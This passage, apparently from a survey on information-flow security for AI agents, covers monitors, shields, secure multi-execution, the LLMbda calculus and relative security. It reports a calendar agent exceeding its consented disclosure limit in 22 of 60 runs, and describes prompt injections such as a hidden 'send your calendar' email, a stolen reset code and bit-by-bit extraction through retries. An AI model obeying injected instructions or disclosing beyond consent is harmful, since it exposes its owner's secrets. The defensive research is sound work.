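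A monitor can also compare the runs that occur in normal use. Finkbeiner calls this sequential monitoring, because the runs arrive one after another and their number has no fixed limit. The basic algorithm stores every run and checks each new one against all combinations of earlier ones. If the policy compares pairs, 10,000 runs make almost 50 million pairs. If OD requires equal outputs for equal low inputs, the monitor needs to store only one run for each low input. But two runs with the same low input and different secrets may never occur, and when they do, the second run's output completes any leak unless the monitor blocks it.

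### Secure multi-execution

In *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution*, Devriese and Piessens propose running a program once for each security level to prevent leaks instead of looking for them.

1. The low copy receives the real low inputs, and a fixed default value in place of every secret. Only its low outputs are released.
2. The high copy receives all the real inputs. Only its high outputs are released.

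With the default h = 0, the leaky program {0A, 1B} now always offers A, because the low copy never receives the real h. The high copy can still write the true reason into the owner's private diary. The low copy should also run first, since otherwise the timing of the outsider's answer might depend on h.

Secure programs keep their behaviour, a property that a later article, also titled *Secure multi-execution* (2016), calls transparency. If a program satisfies noninterference, its low outputs are the same with the default value as with the real secret, so the method avoids the false alarms of taint tracking. According to *Transparent IFC Enforcement*, all known techniques with this advantage run all or parts of the program several times.

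Secure multi-execution takes additional computation because it runs a copy of the program for each security level. If ten people each have secrets, and each outsider may know those of a different group, there can be up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 levels. The method also silently changes what a leaky program does. With two levels, a supervisor learns of the leak only if she also compares the low outputs of the two copies. Finkbeiner gives secure multi-execution as an example of parallel monitoring, in which a monitor receives a fixed number of runs in parallel.

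For AI agents, the equivalent is to generate each disclosure from authorized information alone. Pandey and colleagues point out that this also gives up any benefit of using the remaining information. For example, an assistant without access to a dentist's appointment cannot deliberately avoid offering the slot immediately after it.

### Observed and constructed traces

Observation alone can never reveal a violation of GNI, because a missing run may still appear. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) deals with this by giving the monitor a generator, a function that constructs further traces from the observed ones.

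Their example is initial-state opacity, which requires every run to look, from outside, like some run that starts in a public state. A monitor that only observes can never report a violation of this policy. It can if the generator lists all runs that start in a public state, possibly with some that the system cannot produce. If no listed run looks like the observed one, the system has no matching run that starts in a public state, so the monitor can report a violation.

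A single observed run can therefore show that the assistant {0A, 0B, 1A} violates GNI. Suppose the monitor observes 0B. GNI then requires a run with h = 1 and an offer of B. A generator based on the program text lists 1A as the only run with h = 1, so the required run does not exist.

However, someone has to supply a suitable generator. If it lists too many traces, for example both 1A and 1B, the monitor misses the violation. If it leaves out a run that the system can produce, the monitor may raise a false alarm. For OD, false alarms can instead come from including traces that the system cannot produce, since an invented run may differ from the observed one when no real run does. Replaying the program with another secret avoids this, because it produces a real run.

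Some specifications refer to runs that the system need not produce. Linearizability, the usual standard for concurrent data structures, requires the results of each run to agree with some order in which the operations could have happened one at a time. Three operations have at most six orders, so a monitor can construct all of them and judge the observed run without waiting for other runs. Chalupa and colleagues also report that constructed traces can help a monitor detect violations much faster, even for policies it could already check by observation alone.

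### What one action can prove

A single action can prove that an agent has violated a trace property. If only Alice may read file F and the record shows that Bob's agent has opened it, the agent has violated the rule, and no other run can change this. The proof requires only a reliable record of who opened what, not knowledge of the program or probabilities. A run without a violation does not prove that the agent will always comply, since it may open the file in the next run.

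The action may count as a breach only because of what came before it. In another experiment by Pandey and colleagues, a calendar agent using the language model Qwen3-30B had consent to disclose a limited total amount of information. Each disclosure was acceptable on its own, but the agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that checked each action against the agent's declared purpose made little difference, with 20 violations in 60 runs. A guard that kept a running total prevented every violation and blocked none of the 120 harmless runs. A limit on the total is a safety property, unlike a limit on what the offers reveal about h, so the guard did not have to compare runs.

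The owner of the scheduling assistant can protect h with the same kind of rule. She can forbid the assistant to open the calendar entry, rather than let it read the reason for the busy slot but forbid it to use that reason in choosing its offers. If nothing else the assistant reads depends on h, an assistant that obeys this rule cannot reveal h. Opening the entry is by itself a breach of the rule, whatever slot the assistant then offers.

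## Learned policies as refinements of permissive specifications

Suppose the owner of the scheduling assistant lets it read the reason for her busy slot, and a learning algorithm rather than a programmer produces the rule for choosing between slots A and B. The algorithm finds the rule by trying offers and collecting rewards. This rule is a learned policy, a trained function from what the agent observes to what it does. Training settles the choice that the specification left open, so the refinement paradox can arise without anyone making a design decision.

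### How training settles an open choice

Let Perm(s) be the non-empty set of actions that a specification permits in state s. The specification describes a system T, the set of all runs in which every action is permitted in the state where it occurs. If a learned policy π takes only permitted actions, its set of runs T_π is a subset of T and therefore a refinement of T, so every trace property of T also holds for T_π. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) similarly describe agents as resolving the nondeterminism of a Markov decision process (MDP) by selecting actions.

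If a policy can take even one forbidden action in a reachable state, this correspondence fails, because the resulting run lies outside T and no proof about T applies to it. Such actions are hard to exclude by training alone, because a neural network usually converts its action scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives every action a probability above zero. A low score for the busy slot makes that offer rare but still possible. To obtain a refinement, a developer has to set the probability of forbidden actions to zero and rescale the remaining probabilities.

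Machine-learning researchers have studied a related kind of freedom, called underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues (2020) trained models that differed only in details such as the random seed. The models scored about equally well on ordinary test data but behaved differently under new conditions. Many different models could meet the requirement of a good test score, and chance determined which one training produced. For the scheduling assistant, the reward may determine which of the permitted policies it learns.

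### Small rewards and large leaks

Suppose slot B comes straight after the busy slot, and the assistant gets a higher reward when meetings start on time. Job interviews often overrun, so when h = 1 the reward is 1.01 for offering A and 1 for offering B. Outsiders otherwise prefer B, so these rewards are swapped when h = 0. The specification permits every offer, and nobody has asked for a leak.

Let p be the probability that the assistant offers the favoured slot. If both values of h are equally likely, an offer reveals

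1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

about h.

| p | Average reward | Leak (bits) | GNI | PNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.005 | 0 | satisfied | satisfied |
| 0.6 | 1.006 | 0.03 | satisfied | violated |
| 0.9 | 1.009 | 0.53 | satisfied | violated |
| 1 | 1.010 | 1 | violated | violated |

Training for reward moves the assistant down the table. If θ is the difference between the network's scores for the two slots, then p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and the average reward rises with θ at the rate 0.01 · p(1 − p). This rate is positive whenever p is between 0 and 1, so gradient training keeps raising p, however small the difference in reward. The training increases the reward by about half a per cent and causes the whole secret to leak.

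Training by this method approaches p = 1 without reaching it, but deployment can set p to 1 in a single step. Developers often let an agent choose actions at random during training and then deploy only the most probable action in each state. Doing this when p = 0.6 removes the traces 0A and 1B, adds none, and raises the leak from 0.03 bits to 1 bit.

As the number of secrets grows, a smaller share of the possible policies is safe. A deterministic learned policy assigns one action to each secret, so with 10 secrets and 5 permitted actions there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 possible policies. Only 5 of these policies ignore the secret, one for each action. Another 113,400 use each action for exactly two secrets. If all secrets are equally likely, each of those 113,400 policies reveals log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits about the secret, the most that five actions can reveal.

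These counts are not probabilities of what training will find, because training does not pick a learned policy at random. A good algorithm will probably find a policy that ignores the secret if the same action earns the most reward for every secret, but it will tend to find one that leaks if the best action differs from secret to secret, even slightly.

### What a shield can enforce

A shield is a program that stands between an agent and its environment and replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. In the classical version, the designer uses a model of the environment to find the states from which the agent can avoid every bad state with certainty. The shield then blocks any action that might lead out of this set. This guarantees safety whatever the learned policy does, provided the model is right. A classical shield is also maximally permissive, meaning it never interferes with an agent that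 is already safe.

Shields can enforce liveness too. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) shifts a trained agent's action probabilities towards actions that make progress on a goal, such as returning to a charging station again and again. An operator can strengthen the shift by raising a parameter when the battery runs low. The method needs a map of which states can follow which, but not the transition probabilities or the inner workings of the learned policy. Each requirement it enforces is a set of acceptable runs, and therefore a trace property.

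A shield that leaves the choice of slot open cannot enforce noninterference. Heck and colleagues prove that if a shield leaves several learned policies unchanged, it also leaves unchanged any mixture of them, meaning a learned policy whose every history could have come from one of the originals. Suppose one assistant always offers A and another always offers B. Both are secure, so a permissive shield should leave them unchanged. The leaky assistant {0A, 1B} is a mixture of the two, because the history "h = 0, offer A" fits the first and "h = 1, offer B" fits the second. The shield must therefore leave it unchanged too. The argument is the same one that showed earlier that no trace property is equivalent to noninterference, now applied to a mechanism. It holds even though these shields receive the agent's probabilities for each action, not just the action it takes.

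Limits on the probability of disaster cause a similar problem. Suppose an agent reaches one of two states with equal probability, and in each it can choose between a safe action and one that ends in disaster. If the probability of disaster must not exceed 0.5, the agent may take the dangerous action in one state but not in both. A shield with access only to the current history has no information about what the agent would have done in the other state. Allowing the dangerous action in both states is unsafe, and blocking it in either interferes with some agent that was within the limit. Heck and colleagues conclude that no shield for such limits can be both safe and maximally permissive.

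They offer several compromises. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about all other histories. In their experiments, such shields permitted the same actions as classical ones. An optimistic shield assumes the best. It blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions in the experiments, but its safety guarantee is weaker. A third design commits in advance to some of the risky choices and blocks the rest, so that allowing any further learned policy would break the limit. For secrecy, the counterpart of this third design is to commit to one slot.

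A shield can also cause a leak. Suppose the owner adds the safety rule that she must have time to travel, and the interview is the only place too far away for her to reach slot A in time. An assistant that always offered A was secure, but with the shield it offers A when h = 0 and B when h = 1. The shield enforces the rule correctly, but the set of actions it permits depends on the secret.

### Withholding the secret or fixing the choice

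The simplest remedy is again to keep the assistant from reading h, which works whatever weights training produces. The reward may still depend on h during training, but the assistant can respond only to the average reward over both values of h.

Other inputs may still reveal h. If the assistant cannot read the reason for an appointment but can read its address, it may be able to guess h correctly nine times out of ten. Following the address then earns more reward, and an assistant that does so leaks 0.53 bits about h. Removing h from the inputs is also not enough if the environment reacts to h. If a busy owner accepts proposed slots less often before an interview, an assistant that ignores h may still produce different visible results for different values of h.

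A designer who wants to keep h available for other tasks can fix the offer with a rule outside the network, such as "offer the earlier free slot". This meets the requirement that each low input have exactly one low output. It also prevents learning from improving this decision, even in ways that would have been harmless.

Fixing the distribution still allows outputs to vary. The network determines whether to make an offer, based on factors unrelated to h, and a separate fair coin toss selects the slot. The agent must not be able to reject a result and toss again, or it could repeat the toss until the favoured slot came up.

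Rewarding randomness is a weaker substitute. Many training methods add a bonus for entropy, which keeps the agent from settling on one action too early. With a bonus of α times the entropy (measured with natural logarithms), the best value of p in the example is 1/(1 + e^(−0.01/α)). For α = 0.01 this is 0.73, which leaks 0.16 bits. For α = 0.1 it is 0.525, which leaks about 0.002 bits. A larger bonus shrinks the leak but doesn't eliminate it, and the leak's size depends on how the bonus compares with differences in reward that the designer may not know.

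### Putting the comparison into the objective

A designer can also reward the agent for satisfying the hyperproperty itself. *HYPRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) presents a method that turns a HyperLTL formula into a reward in two steps before training begins.

The first step is Skolemization, which replaces each "there exists" with a function. The formula

∀π ∃π′. φ(π, π′) becomes ∃f ∀π. φ(π, f(π)),

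where f supplies a suitable partner for every run π. The network learns f together with the behaviour that produces π. During a run, it must choose the partner's next action from the part of π that has already happened, like the existential player in the games used for checking generalized noninterference (GNI).

The second step replaces true and false with a number, called robustness, that measures how well a group of runs satisfies the formula. For the requirement that two robots stay less than 3 cells apart, the robustness at a given moment is 3 minus their distance. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "always" takes the smallest value over time, and "eventually" takes the largest. An ordinary learning algorithm then maximizes the expected robustness.

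Hsu and colleagues tested the method on tasks for teams of agents, not on secrecy. In one task, two robots had to reach their goals without colliding. The table shows the average number of steps and collisions after 1,000 training episodes for a standard learning algorithm on its own, with a shield, and with HypRL.

| Map | Standard | With shield | With HypRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 28.0 steps, 0.19 collisions | 17.4 steps, 0 collisions | 7.6 steps, 0.25 collisions |
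| Pentagon | 36.5 steps, 0.28 collisions | 75.2 steps, 0 collisions | 11.9 steps, 0.53 collisions |
| SUNY | 12.0 steps, 0.01 collisions | 11.5 steps, 0 collisions | 12.5 steps, 0 collisions |
| MIT | 41.3 steps, 0.20 collisions | 33.5 steps, 0 collisions | 23.2 steps, 0 collisions |

HypRL found much shorter routes on three maps, but on two of them the robots still collided, on average more often than with the standard algorithm. The shield prevented every collision.

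Hsu and colleagues prove that learned policies optimal for the Skolemized formula are also optimal for the original formula. Their proof does not guarantee that training finds an optimum, or that an optimum satisfies the formula with certainty.

The scheduling assistant shows how large the gap can be. HypRL learns a separate policy for each run in the formula, whereas noninterference compares two runs of the same assistant, so the designer would have to require the two policies to be the same. Suppose she does, and subtracts a penalty λ whenever a run with h = 0 and an independent run with h = 1 end in different offers. An assistant that always offers the favoured slot earns 1.01 − λ. One that always offers A earns 1.005, because A is the favoured slot half the time. The secure assistant is therefore optimal if λ is above 0.005.

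Now let λ = 0.01 and start training from a fair coin for both values of h. At that point, changing the offers for one value of h alone does not change how often the two runs disagree, so the reward pushes the assistant towards the favoured slots. As p rises, disagreement becomes more frequent, and the two forces balance at

p = 0.5 + 0.0025/λ = 0.75.

At this point the assistant leaks 0.19 bits, and an exact gradient method stops if it treats both values of h symmetrically. Random variation during training would eventually push the assistant away from this point and towards one of the constant rules, but the theorem doesn't establish when. The designer still has to test or verify the assistant that training produces.

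### Computing a scheduler that hides the secret

A designer with a complete model of the environment can compute a scheduler instead of training one. The scheduler must satisfy a probabilistic form of initial-state opacity, which requires an outsider's observations to be equally probable whichever secret state the run started in. Unlike withholding h, this approach can compensate for an environment that reacts to the secret.

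Gerlach and colleagues give algorithms for requirements of this kind. Suppose outsiders may book a slot before the offer goes out, so the assistant does not fully control what it can offer. Depending on the scheduler, the probability that it offers A lies between 0.2 and 0.7 when h = 0, and between 0.5 and 0.9 when h = 1. A scheduler with memory and coin tosses can produce any value in these ranges, so it can hide h by choosing the same value between 0.5 and 0.7 in both cases. If the ranges did not overlap, no scheduler could hide h. The same test works for any number of secrets. The scheduler has to know h to hide it, so the secret cannot be withheld from the scheduler.

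Some requirements compare runs step by step, so checking them requires copies of the system side by side. An unrestricted planner for the combined system might then let one copy react to what happens in another. No real assistant can do this, because when h = 0 it has no access to the run it would have had with h = 1. *Decentralized Planning Using Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (Pontiggia, Macák et al., 2025) addresses the same difficulty for robots that cannot see each other. Its algorithm computes the best joint scheduler and tries to split it into one for each robot. If the split fails, the algorithm excludes that joint scheduler and searches again. The paper also proves that planning of this kind over an unlimited time is undecidable.

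### A guarantee for every model: the LLMbda calculus

Nobody has a complete description of how an agent built on a large language model chooses its actions, and retraining may change that behavior at any time. A proof can instead leave the language model unspecified and show that the surrounding program is secure for every model that could take its place.

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) does this for LLMbda, a small programming language for agents with built-in taint tracking. Conversations with the language model carry labels too, such as "secret" or "untrusted". Sending a secret value to the model marks the conversation as secret, and every later response gets the same mark, including any code the model writes. The program can clear a conversation or open a temporary copy of it.

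A scheduling assistant in LLMbda could open a fresh conversation, send the model only the free slots and forward its answer to the outsider. If the program also sent the reason for the busy slot, the answer would carry the label "secret", and a check in the function that sends email would stop the run. The language prevents h from influencing a public result through the model, without making the model ignore h.

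The main theorem establishes a termination-insensitive form of probabilistic noninterference (PNI). Suppose two starting situations look the same to an observer. Each leads to a distribution over visible results, whose probabilities may add up to less than 1 because some runs never finish. Then the two distributions are compatible, meaning that some third distribution, with total probability at most 1, gives every result at least as much probability as either of them.

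If all runs finish, compatible distributions are equal. If some do not, the guarantee can be weak. Suppose that when h = 0 the assistant offers A half the time and otherwise hangs, and when h = 1 it offers B half the time and otherwise hangs. The two distributions are compatible because a fair coin between A and B gives each result at least as much probability as either distribution does. Yet anyone who receives an offer learns h. Garby and colleagues prove that the statistical distance between compatible distributions is at most their average probability of not finishing. In this example, the distance equals that bound, 0.5.

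The theorem covers every program in the language and treats the language model as a parameter. Its conditions are these:

- The designer has labelled the secret inputs correctly.
- The model's responses depend only on the conversation that the program sends it. A service that remembered earlier conversations would violate this.
- The observer does not learn from running time or from whether a run finishes.

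The last condition matters when a program can be restarted. Garby and colleagues point to CaMeL, an earlier defence for agents, which checks information flow inside an interpreter but retries failed runs from outside it. Each blocked run can reveal a bit, so an attacker who controls the retries can collect a secret one bit at a time. In LLMbda, the retry loop is part of the labelled program.

Agents sometimes must act on untrusted data, for instance to pay a friend whose bank details are on a website. LLMbda therefore has an operation that marks untrusted data as trusted. A second theorem shows that this operation cannot expose secrets if trust and secrecy are independent parts of the labels. The operation may still let an attacker influence what the agent does.

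Garby and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean, a proof assistant, and tested an agent on simulated banking tasks, some of which contained hidden instructions from an attacker. With the language model GPT-5.2, the agent completed 36 of 48 attack-free tasks. CaMeL completed 32 with its security checks off and 18 with them on. Across three language models, the new agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The tests covered only banking tasks and measured resistance to manipulation, whereas the first theorem is equally about secrecy.

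### Relative security

Strict noninterference would forbid an assistant from telling strangers when its owner is free, even though that is its task. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) therefore compares an agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same runtime monitor but never obeys instructions hidden in emails or web pages. The real agent is relatively secure if, whenever an attacker can tell two secrets apart by observing it, some input would also let the attacker tell them apart through the reference agent.

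Suppose an agent sends its owner's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker who emails it the hidden instruction "send your calendar" gets only what a genuine meeting request would get, so the agent is relatively secure against that email. If the agent also holds a password reset code and a hidden instruction makes it send the code, it is not relatively secure, because no email makes the reference agent send the code.

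Dongol's fence theorem gives a general defence. The monitor takes away certain tools when the agent first reads untrusted content and never returns them. The agent is then relatively secure, whatever its plan, if

- hidden instructions can call only the tools that the monitor takes away,
- each obeyed instruction makes a single call, and
- the times at which the model obeys follow a schedule fixed in advance, independent of the secrets and of the monitor's answers.

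This result covers finite runs. For runs that may go on forever, the model must also be unable to follow hidden instructions endlessly without returning to the plan.

The fence must come before the agent reads the untrusted email. If the agent reads the email, then a secret, and only then gives up its power to send messages, an instruction in the email can make it send the secret before the fence. Giving up the power between the two reads protects the new secret but not anything already in the agent's memory.

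The theorem assumes an attacker who sees the contents and order of messages but not their timing. It compares only runs in which the attacker receives the same number of messages between consecutive untrusted reads, so it can miss a secret encoded in that number. The surrounding software must send every tool call through the monitor, hide refusals from the attacker, and prevent the model from skipping steps of the plan. Dongol checked the proofs in Isabelle and used the framework to prove or refute security for 25 example agents.

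Relative security does not address the leak that training caused in the scheduling assistant. The plan contains the model's intended work, so if the learned rule is "A when h = 1, B when h = 0", the reference agent follows it too, and the leak becomes part of the baseline. The definition also allows an injection to reveal much more per run than the reference does. Suppose the reference reveals whether one guess at a password is right. For any two passwords, some guess distinguishes them, so an agent that sends out the whole password still counts as relatively secure. Dongol defines a stricter, uniform version that excludes this case.

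Limiting what the plan itself reveals requires a separate proof about the reference agent, for example that its messages depend only on which slots are free. Dongol shows that any such limit carries over to a relatively secure agent. For the scheduling assistant, the proof about the reference agent would have to account for the learned choice between A and B.

### What further training can undo

Further training may change which permitted actions an agent chooses. If a shield keeps the agent within the permitted set, its new behaviour still refines the specification, but may not refine its earlier behaviour. The agent therefore still satisfies every trace property that the specification satisfies. Properties proved only for the old weights need new proofs, as with the retrained loan model.

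| Remedy | Does the guarantee cover the new weights? | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the secret | yes | The inputs, and an environment that does not react to the secret |
| Fix the offer by a rule | yes | The rule, outside the network |
| Fix the distribution | yes | The coin, outside the network |
| Reward agreement between runs | no | – |
| Compute an opaque scheduler | no, if training then changes it | – |
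| LLMbda | yes | The labels and the program, and a model without hidden memory |
| Relative security with a fence | yes, within the permitted class of behaviour | The plan, the monitor and the tools that injections can call |

A guarantee survives an update to the weights when its proof holds for all weights, or for a class that includes the new ones. Rewarding agreement gives no such proof, even before the update. If a developer continues training without the penalty, the 0.01 difference in reward again pushes the assistant towards offers that reveal h.

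Training can also put a secret into the weights. If the developer trains the assistant on the owner's old emails and one of them mentions the interview, the assistant may offer a different slot even though h is not among its inputs. Withholding h at run time does not prevent this leak, because it only ensures that h makes no difference between runs with the same weights. The developer has to keep such emails out of the training data or limit their influence, for example with differential privacy.
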